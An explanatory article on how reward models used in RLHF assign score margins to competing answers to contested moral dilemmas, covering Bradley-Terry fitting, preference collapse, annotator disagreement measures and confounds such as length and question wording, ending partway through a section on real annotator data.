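# How reward models score competing answers to contested moral dilemmas

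## What a reward model does with two answers to a moral dilemma

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number, or score, meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. No team of people could read and rate every answer that a language model produces during training, so the reward model rates them instead, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Moral dilemmas are hard for this method because careful people who understand both answers still choose differently, while the model still gives each answer a single score.

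### One dilemma and five answers

Suppose a person writes to a chatbot: "My sister's husband had an affair before they married. She doesn't know. Should I tell her?" The chatbot could reply in at least five ways.

- Tell her: "You should tell her. She married him without knowing something important, and she has a right to decide what it means to her."
- Do not tell her: "You should not tell her. It happened before the wedding, and hearing it now would hurt her over something she cannot change."
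- A hedged "tell her": "I think you should probably tell her, but I'm not certain. A lot depends on whether she would want to know, and you know her better than I do."
- A balanced survey: "Honesty and her right to know speak for telling her. The time that has passed and the harm to the marriage speak against it. People who love her could come down on either side."
- A refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't advise on private family matters. A counsellor may be able to help."

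"Tell her" and "do not tell her" each give a verdict, a statement of what the person should do. The hedged answer gives a verdict and expresses doubt. The survey and the refusal are non-verdict answers, as a clarifying question such as "Has she ever said whether she would want to know?" would be. Any two answers to the same prompt form a response pair, so these five answers make ten pairs. Only one pair consists of two plain, opposite verdicts. In the other nine, the answers differ in form and sometimes also in verdict.

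People disagree about everyday dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), two annotators choosing an action for the same dilemma agreed only about two thirds of the time. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), annotators agreed fully on a yes-or-no decision about reporting in 61 per cent of cases.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that made reward models important. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards the answers that scored well.

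*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected its comparisons. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of six grades running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equally good, so an annotator who felt torn about the sister would still have had to choose between them. The team left out the option of a tie to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

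Developers usually replace divided votes with a single majority label. The NVIDIA team instead kept the three most similar votes on each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the pair if those three votes were too far apart (10 per cent of tasks) or the rounded average was zero (22 per cent of samples). With three annotators, a two-to-one split over the sister would drop out of the data, and the finished model would score such a pair based on what it had learned from other pairs. With five annotators, if three gave "tell her" the same grade and two opposed it, the procedure would keep the three matching votes, and the pair would enter training as if the annotators had all agreed.

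To build the reward model itself, developers usually take an existing language model, the base model, and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength and sets an item's chance of winning a comparison equal to its share of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

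P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the score margin, r_A − r_B. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a score of 7 for "tell her" has no meaning alone. If "do not tell her" also scores 7, the margin is 0 and the predicted chance that a person prefers "tell her" is 50 per cent. A margin of 0.4 gives about 60 per cent, and a margin of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Conversely, an 80/20 division of opinion corresponds to a margin of about 1.4.

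Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. Compared with a margin of zero, where the penalty is 0.69, a confident mistake raises the penalty by much more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. With a margin of 2 in favour of "tell her", for example, the penalty is 0.13 if the label is "tell her" and 2.13 if it is "do not tell her".

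### Kinds of reward model

Some reward models work differently. *RRC* (2026) sorts the mainstream designs into discriminative models, which output a number directly, and generative models, which write out a judgement in words. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds a third class, implicit rewards. Five designs are worth knowing for scoring answers to dilemmas.

The model just described is a Bradley-Terry classifier, trained on which of two answers won. A regression model is instead trained on ratings of single answers, to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the annotators' rating. Wang and colleagues trained both on matched data and found that they performed similarly. On RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the designated better answer higher, a regression model trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0, a plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5,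 and their best combination of the two methods 94.1. Every RewardBench pair has a designated winner, so these scores don't measure how the models handle dilemmas on which people disagree.

Multi-objective models predict several ratings and then combine them. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. All five answers about the sister would get the same weights because they share a prompt. Most of the ratings rose with an answer's wordiness, so the developers subtract a correction for it. Without it, a long survey could outscore a short verdict on length alone.

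Implicit rewards come from policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the natural logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. If training tripled the probability of "tell her" and left that of "do not tell her" unchanged, "tell her" would score higher by about 1.1 times the constant.

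An LLM judge is a language model instructed to say which of two answers is better. It usually outputs a short explanation and a choice of A, B or a tie, without a measure of how much better one answer is. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than other kinds on reward model tests.

Score margins from different reward models are not on the same scale. *reward-lens* (2026) reports typical score differences of 4 to 10 for one Skywork model, which has a Bradley-Terry design, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A gap of 0.1 would therefore be negligible in the Skywork model but large in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's developers multiply its scores by a learned factor, which starts at 100, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula in training. Anyone comparing models has to rescale the margins first or compare only which answer each model scored higher.

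### What a margin does to the policy

A small margin between two scores can have a large effect in training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with the extreme case. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators prefer one of two answers, and the reward model reflects that split exactly by scoring that answer slightly higher. A policy that only maximises its expected score will then give that answer every time.

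Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the starting policy, and its usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this combined objective has an exact form. Lambert's derivation gathers the reward and the penalty into a single divergence, between the policy and a target distribution built from the starting policy and the scores. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy equals the target. In the notation of Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the result is

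trained policy(answer) ∝ starting policy(answer) × exp(β r)

Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B cancels the unknown constant of proportionality and shows that a margin of d multiplies the starting policy's odds of A over B by exp(β d). With d = 2 and β = 1, the factor is about 7.4. If the starting policy gave "tell her" and "do not tell her" equally often, the trained policy would give "tell her" 88 per cent of the time when it gave one of the two. If the starting policy gave "do not tell her" nine times as often as "tell her", that figure would be only 45 per cent.

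Papers define β differently. Christian and colleagues multiply the reward by β, so a large β gives the scores a strong influence. Lambert and Xiao's team multiply the penalty by β, which leaves the reward divided by β, so the scores have a strong influence when β is small. The two conventions coincide at β = 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses β as the weight on the penalty and gives its usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to 10 to 100 in the formula above. The table uses that formula's convention.

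| Margin d | Predicted share preferring A | Odds multiplier, β = 1 | Odds multiplier, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.5 | 55 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | about 485 million |

At β = 1, a policy with no initial leaning would give the two answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. At the lowest β in common use, it would almost always give the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues calculate that, for an 80/20 split, the ideal policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. So even if the reward model's margin on the sister's dilemma were accurate, the policy might not reflect how divided people are. Both teams propose changes to the penalty that would keep the policy closer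 to the actual proportions.

These numbers describe an ideal end point that actual training only approximates. Developers can also stop training early, and Xiao's team thinks, based on public information, that OpenAI has done so. A policy can also phrase "tell her" in thousands of ways, so the effect on its moral advice depends on whether the margin holds across phrasings. If each wording of "tell her" outscored its counterpart by the same amount, the odds of that verdict would shift by roughly the factor in the table. A margin that came from one well-written sentence would be weaker evidence of a moral leaning.

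### When a pair is contested

A contested pair is a pair of responses on which competent annotators disagree because they weigh values differently, not because some of them made a mistake. For example, an annotator who puts honesty first picks "tell her", while one who cares more about sparing the sister pain picks "do not tell her".

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, list carelessness, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces among the causes of labelling errors. An annotator who voted in the mistaken belief that the affair was still going on would be making such an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting these errors, for instance by clarifying the guidelines, but recording and studying disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs. Annotators might also have no preference between two equally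 good answers, such as two wordings of "tell her" with the same reasons. Xu and colleagues treat this as shared indifference, not disagreement.

Researchers differ on how much real-world disagreement is error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements in two datasets of general chat by hand and concluded that over 75 per cent involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. They tagged errors in 14 per cent of the cases from one dataset and 24 per cent from the other. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum's team reports that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Zhang's team has more direct evidence because it read the cases, but its findings may not apply to moral disagreements, such as those over loyalty and honesty.

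*Moral Safety in LLMs* comes closer to the sister's case. Its three annotators agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person in each of 100 dilemmas, but only moderately on what to do. Careless annotators would probably have disagreed on both, so the disagreement about what to do looks like a real difference over values, though the sample is small.

Telling error from honest disagreement is harder for individual pairs. Xu and colleagues report that annotators' written reasons help, but don't settle every case. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a mechanical test that counts a label as an error if the recorded winner has the lower quality grade. This test will catch slips, but it could also count sincere dissent as an error if the recorded winner came from the majority and the grade from the dissenter.

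The score margin cannot distinguish two equally good answers from two verdicts that divide the public evenly and are firmly held on each side, because a margin of zero fits both cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that when people are divided over two answers, a reward model should ideally score them as a tie or favour one only slightly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls some preferences "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" and questions whether one reward model can capture their full range.

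Finding out whether existing models come near that ideal requires measuring how large the margin between "tell her" and "do not tell her" is, compared with the margins on pairs where annotators agree. It also requires checking which verdict scores higher and whether the same moral position wins across other dilemmas. Form matters too, since the plain "tell her" may outscore the hedged one, and the survey or the refusal could score above both or far below. A second reward model, built on a different base model or trained on different annotators' judgments, might rank the five answers differently.

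## How contested pairs are built and scored

A fair test of how reward models score opposing answers, such as "tell her" and "do not tell her", needs dilemmas that divide people and written answers that differ in little besides their verdict. Researchers have collected many divisive dilemmas but far fewer well-matched answers. Most of the direct evidence on how reward models score moral text comes from items with an agreed correct answer.

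### Where the dilemmas come from

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoralChoice, a survey that puts moral questions to 28 language models. Its 680 high-ambiguity scenarios are designed to be divisive, and each offers two actions that are both open to objection. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. The team began with ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill", and wrote ten scenarios for each rule by hand. They used these examples to generate 2,000 drafts with an OpenAI model, then removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Annotators labelled the rules that each action breaks, so researchers could sort results by the value at stake.

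However, the team itself decided that these 680 scenarios were ambiguous. It asked annotators whether one action was clearly better, but only for a companion set of easy scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Some of the 680 may therefore have a clear favourite. For example, when a friend has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work, many people might find it easy to choose between telling the colleague and keeping quiet.

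*Moral Safety in LLMs* has actual votes, on 100 dilemmas adapted from an existing collection called DailyDilemmas. In one of them, a teacher has seen a close friend, also a teacher, bullying pupils, and can report it or stay silent. Three annotators chose an action from the dilemma alone, then chose again after reading what would follow from each option. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 before they read the consequences and 0.36 afterwards. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

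κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement was 66 per cent on the first reading and chance agreement was 50 per cent, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.50, or 0.32. Reading the consequences barely raised it, so most of the disagreement probably didn't come from different guesses about what would happen. Kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.46, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), where nine people labelled 50 cases from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

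A dataset with a low kappa can still contain many dilemmas on which all the annotators agree. Three people choosing between two options either all agree or split two to one, and the published agreement rates imply that the DailyDilemmas annotators were unanimous on 49 of the 100 dilemmas at first and on 52 after reading the consequences. A two-to-one split is also weak evidence that a particular dilemma is contested. If 80 per cent of the public would report the bullying friend, three people picked at random would still split two to one 48 per cent of the time.

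Reddit offers larger crowds on the forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and commenters reply with coded verdicts. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) classified a post as controversial if the majority verdict fell below 70 per cent, a threshold taken from another forum that collects divisive posts. About 2,500 of the test cases, or 45 per cent, were controversial. The paper's best method for predicting a particular commenter's verdict had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives both verdicts equal weight, of 78 overall but 61 on the controversial posts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70/30 split corresponds to a score margin of 0.85, so an accurate reward model should keep its margins below that on such posts.

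Reddit commenters choose which posts to judge, so they are not a random sample. They also judge whether someone behaved badly, while a person writing to a chatbot usually wants to know what to do next. A researcher would therefore have to rewrite the posts as requests for advice.

These collections all record disagreement about actions, which may differ from the disagreement about written answers that a contested pair requires. A person who would tell the sister might still prefer a thoughtful answer that argues against telling her over a blunt one that argues for it. The safest approach is to collect new votes on the answers themselves.

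### Measuring how divided people are over a pair

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did collect votes on answers. They gathered 25 votes on each of 500 response pairs, ten pairs for each of 50 prompts. The prompts are open-ended chat requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", so the results apply to moral dilemmas only by analogy, but the measure works for any pair. If C_A people prefer answer A, C_B prefer answer B and C_tie call it a tie, out of C_total votes, then

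disagreement = 1 − (max(C_A, C_B) + 0.5 × C_tie) / C_total

Suppose that 11 people prefer "tell her", 9 prefer "do not tell her" and 5 call it a tie. Splitting the ties equally gives the larger camp, "tell her", 13.5 of the 25 votes, or a share of 0.54. The disagreement is the remaining 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5. A share of 0.54 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of only 0.16.

The formula equals 0.5 − gap / (2 × votes), where the gap is the difference in size between the two camps. For a given number of votes, only the gap matters, so a pair that every voter calls a tie and a pair that splits voters evenly both give 0.5, and both fit a score margin of zero.

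Shannon entropy, which measures how widely votes spread over the options, can separate the two cases. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is an option's share of the vote. Jiang's team also reports entropy for its pairs.

| Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie | Disagreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
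| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Entropy is also flawed because it counts ties as a third category, so it is higher for the 11–9–5 vote than for the almost perfect split. If annotators can mark a preference as strong or weak, entropy also rises when they all prefer the same answer but differ in how strongly they prefer it. The simplest remedy is to report all three counts. Zhang and colleagues instead remove pairs on which every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. This excludes cases of shared indifference, but it would also remove a pair on which people leaned slightly in opposite directions.

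The strictest "high disagreement" subset in *Artificial Hivemind* contains the 300 most divided of the 500 pairs, so it probably includes many with a fairly clear favourite. Reward model scores matched human ratings less well on the high-disagreement subsets than on the full set.

### Turning a moral dataset into scored pairs

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) converted several existing datasets into pairs that a reward model can score. They tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models and 11 of them policies scored through their implicit rewards. They analysed five of the dedicated models in depth, all of which had done well on RewardBench. Accuracy, as on RewardBench, is the share of pairs in which the designated answer scores higher, and guessing would give 0.5.

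Their largest source was ETHICS, a dataset with five subsets named after ideas in moral philosophy. They built its 24,920 pairs differently for each subset:

- Commonsense pairs set an acceptable action against an unacceptable one.
- Justice pairs set a reasonable statement about a scenario against an unreasonable one.
- Deontology pairs do the same with excuses.
- Virtue pairs set a trait that fits a character against one that doesn't. For a person who vacuums the living room every hour, "obsessed" is right and "selfish" is wrong.
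- Utilitarianism pairs set a more pleasant situation against a less pleasant one.

The table gives accuracy on the dataset's normal split. Overall accuracy on the harder split was at most 0.033 lower.

| Model | Commonsense | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 0.557 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.958 | 0.497 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.543 | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.960 | 0.585 |
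| INF-ORM-70B | 0.481 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.417 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.762 | 0.916 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.544 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.613 | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.949 | 0.506 |

Two patterns in these reward models' results come largely from the prompt. The models appear to be good at judging duties, fairness and character but close to chance on consequences, and INF-ORM-70B has the lowest accuracy on two subsets despite having the highest RewardBench score of the five.

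For commonsense, the prompt was always the question "Is the following action morally acceptable", and the reward model scored a description of an action as the reply. Neither candidate made sense as an answer, because the question calls for a yes or no. The researchers then tried a prompt that asks for a description of a morally acceptable action. They also fixed the pairing, since about half of the original commonsense pairs had joined unrelated texts. On properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy was 0.394 with the original prompt and 0.996 with the new one, which moved it from last of the five models to first. InternLM2-7B fell from first to fourth, even though its accuracy rose from 0.893 to 0.973. A similar change of prompt raised the range of utilitarianism accuracy from 0.417–0.585 to 0.693–0.787.

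An accuracy of 0.394 means INF-ORM-70B scored the unacceptable action higher in about 61 per cent of pairs. The researchers could recognise this as suspicious because the pairs had correct answers. Contested pairs have no correct answer, so a distortion of the same size could easily be mistaken for a moral leaning.

The improved prompt made little difference on the long Reddit posts about personal conflicts in ETHICS, which resemble real dilemmas more than one-line actions do. The reward models scored an acceptable post above an unacceptable one 55 to 63 per cent of the time with the original prompt and 58 to 66 per cent with the improved one. They were still scoring the posts themselves, not advice about them.

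The five models were more accurate on the other moral dataset, Moral Stories, scoring from 0.880 to 0.951. Each of its 1,000 pairs starts with a situation and an intention, followed by two courses of action with their consequences. In one, Jerry is late for work, can't find his toothbrush, and either buys a new one or uses his partner's. The dataset includes the norm that people should use only their own toothbrush, but the researchers left it out of the prompt to see whether models would favour the right action without it. They conclude that reward models have absorbed social norms.

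That conclusion is plausible, but the consequences described in the answers may have made the pair easier to score correctly. Jerry's colleague compliments his teeth after he buys a toothbrush, while his partner throws him out after he borrows one. A reward model that simply scored happy endings higher would also get this pair right. Scoring the actions without their consequences would distinguish between the two explanations.

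### Recognising a norm and judging a dilemma

High accuracy on these datasets shows that a reward model can usually tell accepted behaviour from unaccepted behaviour. Knowing that Jerry should buy his own toothbrush is little help in deciding whether to tell the sister, where honesty and kindness are both accepted norms and one has to give way. Some items test moral judgement even less. Choosing "obsessed" over "selfish" for the person with the vacuum cleaner mostly requires knowing what the words mean.

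The subset names can also mislead. High accuracy on deontology and low accuracy on utilitarianism do not show that a reward model favours duties over consequences, because no pair sets one against the other. The utilitarianism pairs test whether the model can pick the more pleasant of two situations, which a strict believer in duties could also do.

General quality also cannot replace a direct test. Across the 24 models with RewardBench results, the benchmark score correlated strongly with accuracy on ETHICS (0.78) and Moral Stories (0.76). Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlations were only 0.53 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant. One Skywork model with 27 billion parameters ranked second on RewardBench but scored only 0.649 on Moral Stories, while the smaller Skywork model in the table scored 0.913.

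Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests of social bias are closer in form to contested pairs. Each WinoGender pair repeats one sentence with a different pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a technician. Neither version is correct, so the researchers counted how often each scored higher. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 per cent of pairs. The same method would work equally well for a dilemma with the competing answers "tell her" and "do not tell her".

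Overall averages can mislead here too. Each StereoSet pair contains a stereotypical sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype. Skywork-8B scored the contradicting sentence higher in 49 per cent of all pairs, close to an even split, but in 36 per cent of gender pairs and 60 per cent of religion pairs. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the opposite. Similarly, a reward model could favour honesty in family dilemmas and loyalty in workplace ones, yet appear balanced on average, so results on contested pairs need breaking down by the values in conflict.

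### Matching length and style

The sister's five answers differ in many ways besides their verdicts, so they would make a poor test of moral leaning as they stand. A better pair would be:

- "You should tell her. Honesty matters more here than sparing her pain."
- "You should keep quiet. Sparing her pain matters more here than honesty."

Both verdicts have twelve words, the same structure and almost the same vocabulary. The phrase "keep quiet" avoids the word "not", which would otherwise appear in only one verdict. One pair is not enough, because a verdict might score well just because it ends with "honesty". Testing both verdicts in several different wordings would reveal such accidents.

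Small differences in length can strongly affect which text scores higher. On the utilitarianism pairs, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that each extra token (a word or part of a word) raised the log-odds of scoring higher by 0.07 to 0.14. At that rate, ten extra tokens would turn an even chance into roughly two thirds to four fifths. The rate comes from texts of about 15 words and may not apply to a full page of advice. Length had little effect on accuracy in that test because the two situations had nearly equal lengths, and correcting for length changed accuracy by less than 0.03.

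Researchers can match the lengths of the answers when they write them or correct for length statistically afterwards. Matching is cleaner when the answers give opposing verdicts, but it is difficult when one answer is hedged, because expressing doubt adds words. Adding a neutral sentence to the plain verdict would make that comparison fairer.

Style needs checking even in carefully made data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful advice, counted tokens and hedging words in the preferred and rejected answers of its pairs. The medical pairs were well balanced, with about 221 tokens in the preferred answers and 235 in the rejected ones, and nearly equal numbers of hedges. In the control pairs, the preferred answers were about 30 per cent longer and contained more hedges, and in 41 per cent of pairs only the preferred answer had an exclamation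 mark. The original reward model already tended to score longer answers higher, so this imbalance could have affected the comparison.

### Turning the question round

"Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep this from her?" pose the same choice, but the answer "tell her" means yes to the first question and no to the second. A reward model that simply scored yes answers higher would appear to favour honesty under the first wording and discretion under the second.

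Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this kind of effect in language models that answer questions. The experiment covered 20 established dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when support means saying yes, and p₋ the probability when support means saying no. Then

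stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards yes = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model supports telling the sister with probability 0.9 when that requires answering yes, and 0.3 when it requires answering no. Its stance is then only 0.2 in favour of telling her, while its bias towards answering yes is 0.6.

Every configuration showed such an effect, but the causes differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an apparent pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of it (−0.70) was a pull towards the word "no", and the rest was a pull towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no apparent pull, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Averaging over both versions of the question still gave a usable estimate of a model's stance that agreed with ratings on a graded scale. So did letting models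 answer in free text and having another model classify the decision.

Huang did not test reward models, and a full answer such as "You should tell her" contains no yes or no, so whether reward models give extra points to answers that agree with the question is a separate matter. The same averaging still works on score margins. In an invented example, a reward model scores both verdicts under two prompts.

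| Invented scores | "Tell" | "Do not tell" | Margin for "tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1: "Should I tell her?" | 2.1 | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| Template 2: "Should I keep this from her?" | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

A researcher who used only template 1 would report a preference for honesty and a prediction that 67 per cent of people prefer "tell". Template 2 gives the opposite result, and the two margins average zero, so the apparent moral preference came from the wording. Half the difference between the margins, 0.7, is the bonus for agreeing with the question. If the second margin had been +0.1, the average would have been 0.4, and some preference for telling would have remained.

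Training compares answers to the same prompt, so scores under different prompts have no common zero point. The fall in the score of "tell" from 2.1 to 0.9 therefore cannot be interpreted.

Two templates are a minimum. Scherrer's team asked each question in six forms, combining three styles with two orders of the actions, and found that some language models gave confident but different answers depending on the form. Unrelated text can also change answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding it to MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios made one small model, Qwen3-4B, less likely to choose actions associated with loyalty and more likely to choose those associated with freedom or pleasure. The effect was not consistent across models, so researchers have no standard correction to apply.

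Reward models can be just as sensitive to the prompt. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical but relevant one in 56 per cent of StereoSet pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, the share fell to 13 per cent.

### Comparing different reward models

Reward models can score on very different scales. In the WinoGender test, the average size of the score gap between male and female versions, by occupation, was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore compared models only by which answer each model scored higher.

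Recording only which answer scores higher treats a trivial lead the same as a huge one. When the researchers scored identical inputs again and changed only the batch size, the number of texts processed together, 2 to 20 per cent of the WinoGender results reversed. A contested pair with a tiny margin could reverse in the same way, so each test needs a repeat run to show how many results are numerical noise.

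Ranks preserve more information. A researcher could rank the sister's five answers within each model, or rank the margin between the two verdicts among that model's margins on uncontested pairs. If the margin exceeded 90 per cent of the uncontested margins in one model but only 10 per cent in another, the gap between the verdicts would be far larger by the first model's usual standard, even if the two models score on different scales.

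No published study appears to have used several reward models to score matched opposing, hedged and non-verdict answers to high-disagreement dilemmas. The evidence on each kind of answer comes from separate studies with only some of these controls. A similar study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), trained language models to argue about moral dilemmas and checked whether their verdicts flipped when the presentation changed. The reward came from each model's comparisons of its own arguments, so no fixed reward model scored the answers. No human evaluated the trained models' arguments.

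## Score margins when annotators disagree

A reward model that reflected opinion accurately would give a smaller score margin to a pair of answers that splits people 60/40 than to one that splits them 90/10. The standard training method can produce such margins in principle, but in experiments reward models have mostly failed to do so, and majority labels are only part of the reason.

### The margin that fits a split vote

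Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers "tell her" (A), the rest prefer "do not tell her" (B), and the developers train on every vote. Let d be the margin r_A − r_B, and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A. A vote for A then adds a penalty of −ln σ(d), and a vote for B adds −ln(1 − σ(d)), so the average penalty per vote is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

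The slope of L is σ(d) − p. It is negative while the model predicts too small a share for A and positive once the prediction is too large, so the penalty is smallest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The margin that gives the lowest average penalty is 0.41 when annotators split 60/40 and 2.20 when they split 90/10. Using a margin of 2.20 for the 60/40 pair would raise the average penalty from 0.67 to 0.98, because a larger margin increases the penalty on each dissenting vote.

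If the developers keep only the majority label, both splits look unanimous. The penalty is then −ln σ(d) alone, which keeps falling as the margin d grows, so nothing in the loss bounds the margin. In practice, the margin is limited because developers stop training after a few passes through the data, and because the model scores every pair with the same parameters, so raising one margin moves others.

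Because the model's parameters are shared across dilemmas, the labels on similar dilemmas also affect the margin. For example, a model might be trained on thousands of dilemmas that it cannot tell apart, with 60 per cent of the public favouring "tell her" in each. If three random annotators vote on each dilemma, "tell her" wins the majority label in 64.8 per cent of them. The single margin that best fits those labels is 0.61, whereas 0.41 would match the public split. The table repeats the calculation for other splits.

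| Public split | Best margin, every vote | Best margin, majority of 3 | Best margin, majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

Hiring more annotators makes the exaggeration worse if the developers then keep only the majority answer. With 25 votes per dilemma, the 60/40 split would produce a margin of about 1.7, which predicts that 85 per cent of people prefer "tell her".

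### Margins on pairs that divided real annotators

Zhang and colleagues compared score margins with individual votes in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing an answer or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of five-point ratings, has about 12,000 pairs. Zhang's team treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement samples that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

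In MultiPref, annotators' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs, and 11 per cent of all pairs had significant preferences on both sides. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 24 and 15 per cent.

Few of these disagreements were moral, so the experiments mainly test whether reward models' scores reflect differences in taste. In the samples the team read, answer length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting played a part in 20 and 32 per cent, and an underspecified request in 20 and 22 per cent. (A case could have several causes.) In one typical pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Disputes over safety, such as whether to describe acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet, came closest to moral disagreement. They made up 16 per cent of the MultiPref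 sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample.

For each dataset, the team trained reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on merged labels and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref: a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model with a Bradley-Terry design, and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which combines Bradley-Terry and regression training. They did not test these two on HelpSteer2 because both had been trained on parts of it.

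For the Bradley-Terry models, the table shows the average predicted probability that people prefer the answer the model scored higher, which cannot fall below 0.5. For the other models, it shows the average score gap, which is not comparable between Nemotron and the regression models. A pair is "agreed" if no annotator preferred the answer that the majority rejected, and "tied" if most annotators called it a tie.

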